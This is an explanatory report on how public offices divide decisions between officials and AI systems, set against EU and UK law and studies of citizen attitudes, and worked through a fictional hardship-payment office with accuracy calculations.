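# Human oversight and shared decision-making in AI-assisted public administration

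## What human oversight and shared decision-making mean in a public office

Public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide individual cases, such as who receives a benefit or a building permit, which restaurant an inspector visits, or which family a child protection worker calls on. The software may follow rules that programmers wrote or apply patterns it found in past cases. Its output ranges from a risk score to a finished decision letter. Somebody has to settle how much of the decision to leave to the software and how much to the public employees who handle the cases (officials, for short).

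*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor, uses "human oversight" to mean that a person monitors an automated system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. It calls this involvement "meaningful" only if it improves the decisions. Officials and an AI system can divide influence and authority over a decision in several ways, called interaction modes. Under strict oversight, an official decides every case and the AI only informs or recommends. In shared decision-making, officials and the AI both shape the outcome, and each adjusts to the other's corrections. A public body can also let the AI decide cases, with people stepping in rarely or afterwards.

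### What makes a decision administrative

An administrative decision is a ruling in which a public body decides what a particular person may have or must do in a particular case. A city office cannot refuse an applicant without explanation, the way a grocer can drop a supplier, and the applicant cannot take her case to a competing city.

A decision in a public office needs a legal basis. An office has only the powers that a statute or by-law gives it, so an official who grants or refuses a payment must be able to point to the rule that allows it. The decision also needs reasons. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, note that administrative law in most democracies obliges public bodies to give reasons for consequential decisions and communicate them to the people affected, who can then contest the decisions. A specific public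 actor must also answer for the result. An appeal depends on all three requirements. For example, an applicant who gets no reasons does not know what to challenge. AI makes it harder to determine who is accountable. Rystrøm and colleagues report that scholars disagree on whether accountability should fall on the official who relied on the output, the agency that deployed the system or the vendor that built it.

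Discretion is the freedom the law leaves an official to judge what a case requires. A rule that pays €200 to every household below an income line leaves none, while a rule that allows payment where refusal "would cause serious hardship" leaves a good deal, because someone has to decide what counts as serious. Rystrøm and colleagues describe a shift, which Bovens and Zouridis identified in 2002, from officials who exercise discretion case by case to software that encodes it. Whoever approves the software's specification then exercises that discretion once, for every case. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a coded rule that declines a benefit after more than six months of continuous unemployment. The rule looks neutral but may discriminate against women on maternity leave, which an official reviewing an individual case might notice.

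*Human supervision and decision support systems* (2024), from the French data protection authority CNIL, finds automated systems inadequate for decisions, such as those in justice, that require weighing ethical concerns, social context and long-term consequences as well as estimating likelihoods. An official applying a hardship clause has to do similar weighing on a smaller scale.

### A city office with 10,000 applications

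In this fictional example, a city office decides 10,000 applications a year for a hardship payment. The by-law grants the payment to residents with monthly incomes below €1,400 and lets the office pay those with higher incomes if refusal would cause serious hardship. Officials working alone reach the right result in 80% of applications, and the AI working alone does so in 85%. The right result is the one an experienced panel would reach with the whole file and no time limit.

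So officials alone make 2,000 mistakes a year and the AI alone makes 1,500. The error rates don't show how many of these mistakes fall on the same applications. If the officials also get wrong every application that the AI gets wrong, neither judges those 1,500 correctly, and the officials can't improve on the AI's accuracy. If the mistakes never overlap, at least one of them is right about every application, and the difficulty is knowing which to trust when they disagree. A real office will fall somewhere between these extremes.

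### Three modes

The modes take their research names from a typology in *Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, a review by Fragiadakis, Diou and colleagues (2024, revised 2025). They list four elements of any collaboration between people and AI: the tasks, the goals, the interaction and the allocation of tasks. Any of these could be used to classify collaborations, but they choose allocation as perhaps the most useful for evaluation and use it to distinguish three modes.

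In the human-centric mode, people keep the primary authority to decide and use AI for repetitive or data-heavy work. Strict oversight is a tighter version of this mode because it doesn't let an office pass some cases without review, as "primary" authority would. In the symbiotic mode, which corresponds to shared decision-making, people and AI continuously exchange feedback. In the AI-centric mode, which this report calls the AI-led mode, the system leads the decision with minimal human intervention, and information flows mostly from the AI to people.

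*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces the word "symbiotic" to the competing visions of two computing pioneers, J.C.R. Licklider and Douglas Engelbart, whose disagreement left the field with a lasting tension between seeing AI as a teammate and as a tool.

Fragiadakis and colleagues give learning to defer, in which a system identifies cases beyond its limits and passes them to a person, as a key example of symbiosis. The example fits their own definition a little awkwardly, because a system can divide the work this way without receiving any feedback on the cases it hands over. An office that wants shared decision-making needs both the division of work and the exchange of feedback.

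The typology provides a vocabulary and a proposal for measurement, which can help a public office say what it intends, but it offers no evidence that any mode works. Fragiadakis and colleagues say that they had not yet applied the framework in real-world settings. They discuss its implications for manufacturing, healthcare, finance and education, but not government. They also leave out behavioural and ethical factors. These omissions matter in a public office, where a tired official may not read the file and an applicant may not receive a fair hearing.

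### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers and lawyers more often speak of a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) reports a common usage in which a human in the loop retains primary decision-making authority, while a human on the loop supervises and can intervene to correct AI-driven decisions. The European Commission's expert group defined "in the loop" more loosely in its 2019 ethics guidelines, as "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system" (quoted in the law firm Kramer Levin's summary, *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*). An official who could stop any letter but never does arguably meets this looser definition, though she hardly holds primary authority.

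Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the loop metaphor with a causal test based on what happens if the person does nothing. She is in the loop if no decision can be made without her, and on the loop if the decision goes ahead anyway but she could have blocked or changed it. They point out that an influential scale of automation levels treats this difference as just another step. At level 5, the computer acts if the human approves, while at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto.

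In the hardship office, a default setting can determine whether the official is in the loop or on the loop. She is in the loop if refusals wait until she clicks "approve", and on the loop if they go out at five o'clock unless she clicks "stop". The two screens may look almost identical, but on a day when she is ill, unsigned refusals pile up under the first setting and are sent under the second.

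Strict oversight therefore requires a mandatory human sign-off. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), which adopts the three modes, treats "human-centric" and "human-in-the-loop" as synonyms. That goes too far, because requiring a sign-off guarantees only that someone gives it. Under Baum and Laux's definition, a mandatory sign-off counts as human-in-the-loop however routine it becomes, but *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adds that a sign-off given as a matter of routine provides no oversight.

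The AI-led mode puts people on the loop at most. An official who audits last week's decisions can change how the system treats the next applicant, but the audit comes too late to stop those decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also places people over the loop, where they set objectives and review aggregate performance, roughly as a head of department does.

Officials who share decisions with an AI might be either gates or switches in this scheme, because Baum and Laux separate that distinction from the question of whether a person forms her judgement alongside the machine or through it. An office that announces "shared decisions" still has to specify which role its officials have.

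Some researchers would drop the metaphor of a "human in the loop". Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, trace it to control engineering, where a sensor sends information one way and an instruction returns to the machine. They argue that a decision about a benefit has no such return path, and that the phrase mostly makes a system sound safe. They accept one real loop, in which people's corrections retrain the model, but add that nobody designed learning loops to provide oversight and that such systems are far from being deployed where decisions have serious consequences. For shared decision-making, this means that officials' feedback cannot replace a check on the case at hand, because it may improve next month's recommendations and still leave today's wrong refusal in place.

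### A continuum, and why offices still need names

Jadad (2026), in *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships*, stretches the range to five positions, in a conceptual paper that he addresses to leaders of organisations generally:

- Pure Human: AI stays out because it would make the decision worse.
- Centaur: people lead and AI works under their direction.
- Co-equal: each side can redirect the work.
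- Minotaur: AI drives, while people supervise or handle exceptions.
- Pure AI: people stay out because they would make the outcome worse.

Strict oversight is close to Centaur, and shared decision-making is close to Co-equal. The AI-led mode ranges from Minotaur to the edge of Pure AI. For Co-equal, Jadad requires that each participant be able to change how the problem looks, what counts as evidence or what happens next. A risk score that an official may accept or reject does not meet this requirement, however accurate it is.

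He calls the five positions landmarks on a continuous spectrum, which invites an objection to naming modes at all. Engin (2025), in *Human-AI Governance (HAIG)*, revised in March 2026, argues that fixed categories misdescribe how these arrangements behave. Authority moves between people and AI in small steps, and the same model may inform one decision and nearly make another. Authority also moves in both directions: several large online platforms let AI dominate content moderation, then brought back stronger human oversight after wrongful removals had damaged trust. Engin proposes locating each arrangement along three dimensions: who decides, how much human involvement the process requires, and who answers for the outcome.

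Suppose officials in the hardship office read every file closely in the first year. The AI's recommendations prove sound, the backlog grows, and by the third year most officials skim. The work instructions and the sign-off sheet have not changed. Jadad describes the same drift, from Centaur towards Minotaur, in which titles and sign-offs stay human-centred.

But officials need rules they can follow. An official must know from her work instructions whether a refusal needs her signature, and an appeal body must know whether a person decided the case before it arrived. "Somewhat towards the human end" settles neither question. Engin grants that categories give "implementation clarity", and her own framework marks thresholds along the continua where a different kind of safeguard is needed. One is the point where a tax administration stops reviewing every algorithmic determination and starts auditing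 samples. She also acknowledges that there are no validated measures of authority, autonomy and accountability yet, and no long-run studies of her framework in real deployments. Without such measures, an office cannot yet write a position on her continua into its rules.

The objection is right about practice, but an office still needs the named modes in its rules to state who must do what. It also needs to keep checking that the work matches the named mode, because the name will go on looking accurate long after the work has changed.

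### Influence is not authority

Engin defines authority as the legitimate entitlement to act or decide. Influence means affecting the result, and an AI can have a great deal of it without having any authority.

Durham Constabulary, a police force in northern England, deployed its Harm Assessment Risk Tool in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but according to the EDPS briefing, they frequently followed the tool, and observers saw its scores guide decisions on whether to charge suspects or send them to a rehabilitation programme. The briefing borrows the term "quasi-automation" for such arrangements. Frequent agreement does not by itself prove that the tool influenced officers, since they might have reached the same ratings unaided, and the formal rule that officers make the final decision does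 not show which happened.

A person can also hold authority over a decision without influencing it. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), cites EU guidance that someone who routinely applies a system's output without affecting the result does not count as human involvement.

Shared decision-making should mean sharing influence over a decision, while the legal power to grant or refuse stays where the by-law put it. Jadad similarly says that his Co-equal position implies neither equal legal authority nor equal accountability. The city office could give its AI a large say in what happens to an application and still have one official who signs the decision and answers for it. The office could not name the AI as the decision-maker if an applicant asked who refused her.

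### One system, several stages

So far "the decision" has meant a single event, but an application passes through several decision stages, and a system can work in a different mode at each. Baum and Laux illustrate this with a car that prompts the driver to confirm every lane change, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency before anyone could react. Whether the human is in the loop depends on which of these actions is meant.

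The hardship office might arrange its stages like this:

| Stage | What happens | Who acts by default | Mode at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Each application goes to a quick check or a full check | The AI; a team leader looks at the pattern monthly | AI-led |
| Gathering facts | Income and rent records go into the file | The AI collects; the official corrects, and the AI searches again | Shared |
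| Recommendation | The file receives a proposal to grant or refuse | The AI | AI-led, without legal effect |
| Decision | The applicant receives a grant or refusal, with reasons | The official | Strict oversight |
| Appeal | Someone considers the case afresh | A second official, without the AI | Officials alone |

An observer would call this office AI-led at the selection stage but human-led at the decision stage. Engin reports a comparable pattern in finance, where many institutions give AI considerable autonomy in fraud detection but tightly limit its authority to make decisions.

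Selection deserves more suspicion than it usually gets because it can affect decisions even though it refuses nobody. If a quick check takes ten minutes and a full check takes an hour, an application that the AI sends to the quick check reaches the official with less information in the file, and her decision, however careful, depends on that information. A policy that requires "a human in the loop" therefore guarantees very little unless it specifies the stage at which the human is involved.

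### One application, three modes

Mrs Brandt cleans hotel rooms. The payroll register shows that she earned €1,620 last month, above the €1,400 income limit. On her form she declares €900, because the hotel has just cut her hours, and she attaches a letter from her landlord about unpaid rent. The right decision is to pay her, but the AI compares the register with the limit and recommends refusal.

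Under strict oversight, an official receives the AI's recommendation to refuse, with the reason "income above the limit". She notices that the form and the register do not match, rings the hotel and asks for the new contract. She then overrides the AI, meaning that she departs from its recommendation, and gives written reasons for the grant, citing current income and the threat to the tenancy. On a worse day, she reads the AI's reason, glances at the register and signs the refusal. Both decisions are made under strict oversight and carry her signature. Neither decision changes the AI, so it will recommend refusal for the next cleaner whose hours the hotel cuts.

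In shared decision-making, the system detects the conflict between the two incomes and passes the case to the official without recommending anything. The EDPS wants welfare systems to do this when income records conflict with declared income. The official obtains the contract and plans to pay for one month. The AI then shows her earlier cases in which reduced hours lasted a whole season, and after checking the contract's dates she decides on two. Afterwards she records that the register lags behind when hours change. Once colleagues have reviewed her note, the office adjusts the system to request a contract in such cases. The AI and the official both influenced the outcome, but only the official decided it. The risk in this arrangement is that a mistake in her note would have affected every similar case.

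In the AI-led mode, where the law permits it, Mrs Brandt receives a refusal within minutes, and no official has seen her landlord's letter. If she appeals, someone reads the contract and reverses the decision, perhaps after the landlord's deadline has passed. If she does not appeal, the office will probably never learn of the mistake unless her file is included in an audit sample.

Her case makes the officials look better than they are, because a careful official gets it right and the AI gets it wrong. The invented figures imply that in at least 500 other applications a year, officials alone would be wrong and the AI would be right. One of those applicants, refused because an official misread her file, would have done better under the AI-led mode.

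## What the law requires and what citizens accept

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, mainly determines whether the city office may refuse Mrs Brandt's application before any official has opened her file. The article, as published in GDPR.eu's *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a law firm's commentary, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) reads this right as a prohibition in principle, so an office can breach it even if the applicant never invokes it or complains.

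A refusal of the hardship payment clearly has legal effects, and so does a grant. The wording makes no exception for favourable decisions, although an applicant who receives the payment is unlikely to sue.

Article 22 allows solely automated decisions if a contract makes them necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises them and protects the person's rights. A benefits office has no contract with its applicants, and consent is a weak basis because someone who needs the money and has nowhere else to apply can hardly refuse. The remaining basis is authorisation by law, and the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* adds that the accompanying safeguards may include a right to obtain human intervention.

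Such an authorisation can be narrow. Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act lets an authority issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves no discretion. Under such a rule, the hardship office could automate grants to residents below the €1,400 line but not refusals, because applying the hardship clause takes discretion. The office would also face a stricter test whenever an application contained a medical letter, because Article 22 allows automated decisions that use health data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

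Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* lists Article 22 as still in force in the EU. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording it as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are lawful. The proposal would keep authorisation by law, the condition that matters most to public bodies. An office should still check the current text before relying on specific wording.

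### When a score is already the decision

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA, makes it less certain that an official's signature takes a decision outside Article 22. The signature would seem to do so because the automated processing is then no longer the decision's only basis. In that case, the German credit agency SCHUFA automatically calculated a loan applicant's score and passed it to a bank, which refused the loan.

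The Court treated the score itself as the decision. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, traces this to the referring German court's factual finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The Court also saw a gap in legal protection. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's warning that Article 22 could be circumvented if the score counted only as a "preparatory act". In that case, the bank could not have explained a score it had not calculated, and SCHUFA could have replied that it had not made the decision.

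The ruling is narrow. According to the law firm Michalsons, it treats a credit agency's score as an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or end a contract. A hardship payment is not a contract, so the ruling does not directly cover it. The Court's reasoning carries over most easily to an office that buys scores from a vendor or receives them from another authority. An office that runs its own AI holds both the score and the power to decide, so an applicant at least knows whom to ask.

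The phrase "in almost all cases" nevertheless describes a rate of agreement that any office can calculate. Suppose the AI recommends refusal for 4,000 of the 10,000 hardship applications, and officials refuse 3,960 of them. The AI is right on about 85% of applications, so if its error rate is the same for refusals as for other recommendations, about 600 of the 4,000 are wrong. Officials have corrected at most 40. A court that saw these figures could reasonably conclude that the recommendation decides the case. The same rate of agreement would be much weaker evidence of this if the AI were right 99% of the time.

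### What the AI Act adds

Article 22 of the GDPR governs whether a person must take part in a decision. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets out what that person must be able to do, though mainly for systems it classes as high-risk. The Act lists these systems by use, including assessing eligibility for essential public benefits and many uses in policing, migration and education. Systems for building permits and restaurant inspections are not on the list.

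Kastanas and Pavlidis (2025), in *Algorithmic Administration and the EU AI Act*, point out an asymmetry in this scheme. A listed system can escape the high-risk duties if its use poses little risk, but an unlisted system does not acquire them when its use has severe effects. A city could therefore run a permit system under lighter rules than its benefits system, even though a wrongly refused building permit may cost a family far more than a missed hardship payment.

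Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite signs that it is wrong;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output in a particular case;
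- stop the system.

Article 14 does not require the overseer to use these abilities on every file, so it is compatible with an AI-led mode in which officials monitor the system and step in occasionally. However, Kastanas and Pavlidis read it as ruling out merely formal or symbolic oversight, and they add that overseers need adequate documentation and support to intervene.

Article 26 places duties on the "deployer", which here is the city office. The office must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend use if a serious risk appears. It must tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to decide their cases. The office must also ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and representative. This duty would cover Mrs Brandt's out-of-date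 payroll record if the office supplies those records to the AI. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they deploy a high-risk system.

None of these high-risk duties binds the office yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime.

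National law may already demand more. Kastanas and Pavlidis report that French authorities must tell people how much and in what way an algorithm contributed to a decision, even if it only assisted an official. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague struck down SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting social fraud, because it lacked transparency and adequate safeguards. SyRI only flagged people for investigation, so an office can break the law even if it uses AI only at the selection stage.

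### The British test

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, effective February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision.

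The Act also changes the consequences of taking a solely automated decision. An EU benefits office that takes such decisions without an authorising law will usually be acting unlawfully. A UK office may generally take them if it informs the person about the decision and lets her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. If an official signs a decision without meaningfully reviewing it, the decision can therefore be unlawful in the EU, while in the UK the main effect is that the office must provide these safeguards. A British council that treats the signature as genuine review, and so provides none of them, breaks the law.

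The Act does not define "meaningful". The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, addressed much the same question under the old law in its *Guidance on AI and Data Protection*. The regulator expected reviewers to weigh up the recommendation, consider other factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. The guidance therefore indicates how the regulator thinks about human involvement, but does not settle what the new wording requires.

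### Which modes pass

For the hardship office, the rules work out roughly as follows:

| Mode | EU: GDPR Article 22 | EU: AI Act, from December 2027 | UK: Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict oversight | Lawful without special authorisation if the official really weighs the case | The official needs training, authority and support | Outside the rules on automated decisions if her involvement is meaningful |
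| Shared decision-making | The same for cases that an official decides; any that the AI settles alone need an authorising law | The same, and the provider of a system that keeps learning must limit feedback loops that reinforce bias | The same for cases that an official decides; the safeguards apply to the rest |
| AI-led mode | Unlawful unless a law authorises it and provides safeguards | Permitted if people can oversee and stop the system | Generally permitted with safeguards, with stricter conditions for sensitive data |

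Shared decision-making is the hardest to classify because it may include deferral. If the AI decides 6,000 clear applications and passes 4,000 to officials, those 6,000 decisions are solely automated, however carefully officials handle the rest. The office can avoid this by having an official decide every application and using deferral only to choose which ones get more of an official's time.

A nominal signature may fail under all of these laws. An official who signs 120 refusals in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each, while a full check takes an hour. She could not have rung Mrs Brandt's hotel and waited for the contract. Under the EU guidance on routine sign-offs, her signature would not count as human involvement, and the British regulator's older guidance is similar. Training and formal authority under Article 26 are of little use to an official who has no time to exercise them.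 More time alone would not guarantee a sound review, since experiments show that reviewers miss errors even when they do look.

### Whether people want a human to decide

Applicants may reject a lawful arrangement. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a German experiment from 2020 in which Starke and Lünich compared AI with human decision-makers. Participants considered AI less legitimate overall, but more legitimate when it supported people than when it replaced them. They consistently considered fully autonomous decisions illegitimate. Three British studies in *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found milder scepticism. Respondents did not want to exclude AI entirely, and thought it better suited to decisions that were not strongly ideological.

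A Swiss survey suggests that this scepticism has grown. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* compares 1,514 respondents from early 2022 with 1,488 from the summer of 2023, before and after the launch of ChatGPT. Both groups judged the same seven decisions, from detecting fake news to releasing prisoners. The share of answers that called AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%.

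Respondents also chose how best to divide each decision between people and AI. Support for a person deciding alone rose from 18% to 26%, while support for an AI decision that a person always checks fell from 30% to 26%. The most popular choice, a human decision with AI advice, barely changed, from 42% to 41%. That choice comes closest to strict oversight. The survey did not include shared decision-making with feedback in both directions as an option.

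The timing fits a reaction to ChatGPT, but surveys at two points in time cannot rule out other causes. Only the prisoner release scenario is a typical decision for a public body, and it was among the high-stakes scenarios in which about 40% of respondents wanted humans alone to decide in 2023. University graduates' acceptance of AI stayed fairly stable, while people with less education became more critical. The averages hide this difference, which matters to an office that pays hardship benefits because it may serve many people with less education.

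### Accuracy and cost against human involvement

*Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) reports a conjoint experiment that asked people to make trade-offs. Respondents repeatedly chose between two options whose features varied at random. The researchers then estimated how much changing each feature raised or lowered the probability that people chose an option, averaged over all combinations of the other features.

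The 2,143 UK respondents took part in December 2019. All of them compared systems for deciding work visas. They then compared systems for parking permits, with half considering a policy that left local officials little discretion and half a policy that left them a lot. The main effects, in percentage points, were:

| Change to the system | Work visa | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
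|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm is 99% accurate instead of 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Each application costs £100 instead of £10 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| No appeal is possible | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| No information about how the algorithm works | −3 | −5 | −3 |
| Officials make 75% of the decision instead of none | +4 | +3 | +1 |

Accuracy and the possibility of appeal therefore mattered considerably more than the degree of human involvement. The +3 in the last row is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and the researchers could not distinguish the +1 from zero. Horvath and colleagues also found little evidence that greater human involvement made people more tolerant of an inaccurate system.

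They also report that, where officials had much discretion, respondents preferred to cap the human share at 25%. The evidence for this is thin, because the estimated gain of 4 points over no human share is also not statistically significant at the 5% level. The University of Exeter's press summary, *Human input boosts citizens’ acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness*, goes further and says that citizens favour AI where they think officials have too much discretion. Respondents in the experiment were told how much discretion officials had, but were not asked whether they thought it was too much.

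The percentages are a weakness because respondents could not tell what they meant. An official who makes "50% of the decision" might judge hardship herself and leave the income test to the AI, or she might skim the whole case without changing the AI's result. The small effect of human involvement is therefore weak evidence of how much respondents would value an official who actually weighs their case.

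Human involvement appealed more to respondents who preferred dealing with public offices in person or by phone. Their support for a visa system rose from 47% when humans had no share in the decision to 54% when humans had a 75% share. Knowledge about AI made no significant difference.

### Feeling a loss of control

*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) examined how AI in public offices affects people's view of the state. It analysed answers from 1,198 people in the UK, who each read three short scenarios, about taxes, welfare benefits and bail. Each scenario described either human officials at work, AI with its benefits, or AI with its benefits and one problem: the state could no longer manage without the AI, nobody could fully contest its decisions, or nobody could see how it reached them.

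When the scenario described only the benefits, trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but the sense of losing control also rose, by 0.36 points. When the scenario added a problem, trust fell below the level for human officials, and the sense of losing control rose from 4.14 to between 5.36 and 5.43. Around two-thirds of the people who read about a problem wanted the state to use less AI.

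Wuttke and colleagues infer a danger of "failure through success", in which early efficiency gains win support that collapses once people understand the risks. Reading about these risks changed participants' answers immediately, but the experiment cannot show whether the effect lasts or whether people will come to see AI this way as its use spreads. The comparison is also uneven because no scenario added a problem to the account of human officials, such as a two-year backlog or an unanswered appeal. Some of the drop in support may therefore simply reflect having just read a criticism.

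### Why the results differ

The Swiss respondents could reject AI outright, and by 2023 they preferred a human to decide alone in about a quarter of their answers. The British permit experiment did not offer that option, because every system in it used some AI. Participants who wanted a human to decide alone could only choose whichever of two systems they disliked less, and accuracy is a sensible basis for that choice.

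The British respondents were also given an accuracy figure. Applicants rarely have one, and Horvath and colleagues acknowledge that people may not have, or even seek, such complete information. Without a figure, an applicant may take an official's presence as a sign that somebody will catch mistakes. Human involvement would then matter more to her than it did in the experiment, even if accuracy is what she cares about.

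Wuttke and colleagues asked about something different, using statements such as "In this country, we are losing control over the important decisions of government." A person can agree with that and still prefer that the more accurate of two systems handle her parking permit.

The comparison is also harder to make because the permit experiment took place almost three years before ChatGPT appeared. If British opinion has since moved as Swiss opinion did, repeating the experiment might show a stronger preference for human involvement.

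### Being heard before the decision

*Balancing Automation and Discretion* (Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues, 2026) examined the experience of applying more directly. In the study, 43 people used a self-service kiosk to renew an identity card and to apply for social housing. The study used a "Wizard of Oz" design, in which a person behind the scenes plays part or all of the machine's role. Each participant encountered one of three arrangements: AI alone, AI supervised by a human, or a human advised by AI.

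The measurements showed no significant effect of either the arrangement or the stakes. Aljuneidi and colleagues attribute this to the limits of standard questionnaires, but the small sample is at least as good an explanation. The study divided 43 people among three arrangements, or about 14 per group. By a common rule of thumb, comparing two groups requires about 16/*d*² people in each to reliably detect a difference of *d* standard deviations. With groups of 14, the study could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more, which is very large for a survey of attitudes. The null result is therefore compatible with a moderate preference for human decisions.

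In the interviews, participants valued human involvement but wanted it to be meaningful rather than symbolic. They wanted a dialogue before the decision, so that the decision would reflect their circumstances, and another afterwards to make an appeal easier. The interviews covered only 43 volunteers at a kiosk, so they cannot establish how common these wishes are. However, the larger studies also suggest that people value being able to appeal. In the permit experiment, a system lost 9 to 12 points if it did not allow appeals, and the scenario in which nobody could fully contest the AI's decisions sharply increased people's sense of losing control.

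These wishes also resemble the legal safeguards. Where Article 22 permits automated decisions based on a contract or consent, it gives people the right to express their point of view, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The UK's replacement gives similar rights. The law is looser on timing than the interviewees would like, since an office may be able to offer all of this after sending the refusal. A question about the two income figures before the decision could save Mrs Brandt's tenancy.

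## Choosing who decides at each stage

Asking Mrs Brandt about her two income figures before the decision takes an official's time, and the hardship office may not have that time for all 10,000 applications. It has to choose where an official's judgement is worth most. Public managers hear that they should adopt AI but do not always know whether it suits a particular task, as Misra (2025) observes in *Setting Up Human-AI Teams in the Public Interest*. The office can make the choice more manageable by taking the decision stages one at a time:

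1. List the stages. For each one, write down what it produces, who acts by default and which later stages depend on it.
2. Estimate who makes mistakes at each stage, and in which kinds of application.
3. Weigh the stakes of a mistake, the number of cases, how easily someone can undo a mistake, and how much discretion the law leaves.
4. Pick a mode for each stage from those the law allows, and record what finding would change the choice.

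### Estimating who errs where

To estimate the errors, the office draws a random sample of applications. An official decides each one without seeing the AI's output, the AI processes the same file, and the expert panel determines the right result. In the fictional office, the sample comes out like this:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Official right | 70% | 10% |
| Official wrong | 15% | 5% |

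The officials' 80% and the AI's 85% are the same as before, but the office now knows how far the mistakes overlap.

The sample has to be fairly large. Among 400 applications, the AI alone would be right in about 60 and the official alone in about 40. That difference of 20 is about twice its standard error, which is barely enough to conclude that the AI is more accurate. With 1,600 applications, the difference would be about four standard errors, but a panel that needs an hour per file would take 1,600 hours to review them.

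The totals can also hide large differences between kinds of application. Suppose that 7,000 of the year's applications turn on income alone and 3,000 raise the hardship clause:

| | Income alone (7,000) | Hardship clause (3,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 5,600 | 1,400 |
| Only the official right | 200 | 800 |
| Only the AI right | 1,000 | 500 |
| Neither right | 200 | 300 |
| Officials' accuracy | 83% | 73% |
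| AI's accuracy | 94% | 63% |

If the office used the AI's result for the income applications and the officials' result for the others, it would get 8,800 right, or 88%. That is better than either achieves alone, and it doesn't require anyone to correct a result.

This depends on sorting the applications correctly. Mrs Brandt's belongs in the hardship group because of her landlord's letter, but a rule based only on the payroll register would put it in the income group. The law may also be an obstacle, since a rule like Germany's would not let the AI alone refuse anyone above the income line.

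### When the official and the AI disagree

Suppose that under strict oversight the official forms her own view before she sees the AI's recommendation, and that the result stands whenever the two agree. Both are then right in 70% of applications and both are wrong in 5%, and nobody notices those mistakes. They disagree in the remaining 25%, where exactly one of them is right because the office can only grant or refuse.

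Let *q* be the share of disagreements in which the official ends up on the right side. Joint accuracy, in per cent, is then 70 + 25*q*:

| How officials settle disagreements | *q* | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| They always keep their own view | 0.4 | 80% |
| They toss a coin | 0.5 | 82.5% |
| They always follow the AI | 0.6 | 85% |
| They usually recognise who is right | 0.8 | 90% |
| They always recognise who is right | 1.0 | 95% |

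Officials working with the AI outperform the AI alone only when *q* exceeds 0.6. When *q* is between 0.4 and 0.6, officials do better with the AI than without it, but the AI alone would make fewer mistakes.

Telling officials to trust the AI more cannot get them to settle more than 60% of disagreements correctly. Suppose they give way in a share *r* of disagreements, whether or not the AI is right. Joint accuracy is then the 70% of cases that both get right, plus 15*r* points from accepting good advice and 10(1 − *r*) points from rejecting bad advice. This comes to 80 + 5*r*, or at most 85%. To do better, officials must give way more often when the AI is right than when it is wrong. For instance, if they accept 80% of the AI's good corrections, they must also hold firm in more than 30% of the disagreements in which they are right.

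Even a real gain in accuracy may take many hours of review. At *q* = 0.7, joint accuracy is 87.5%, which means 250 more correct results a year than the AI alone. If each review takes ten minutes, 10,000 reviews take about 1,670 hours, or nearly seven hours for each extra correct result. That may be worth the time when a tenancy is at risk, but probably not for a parking permit.

### What the experiments found

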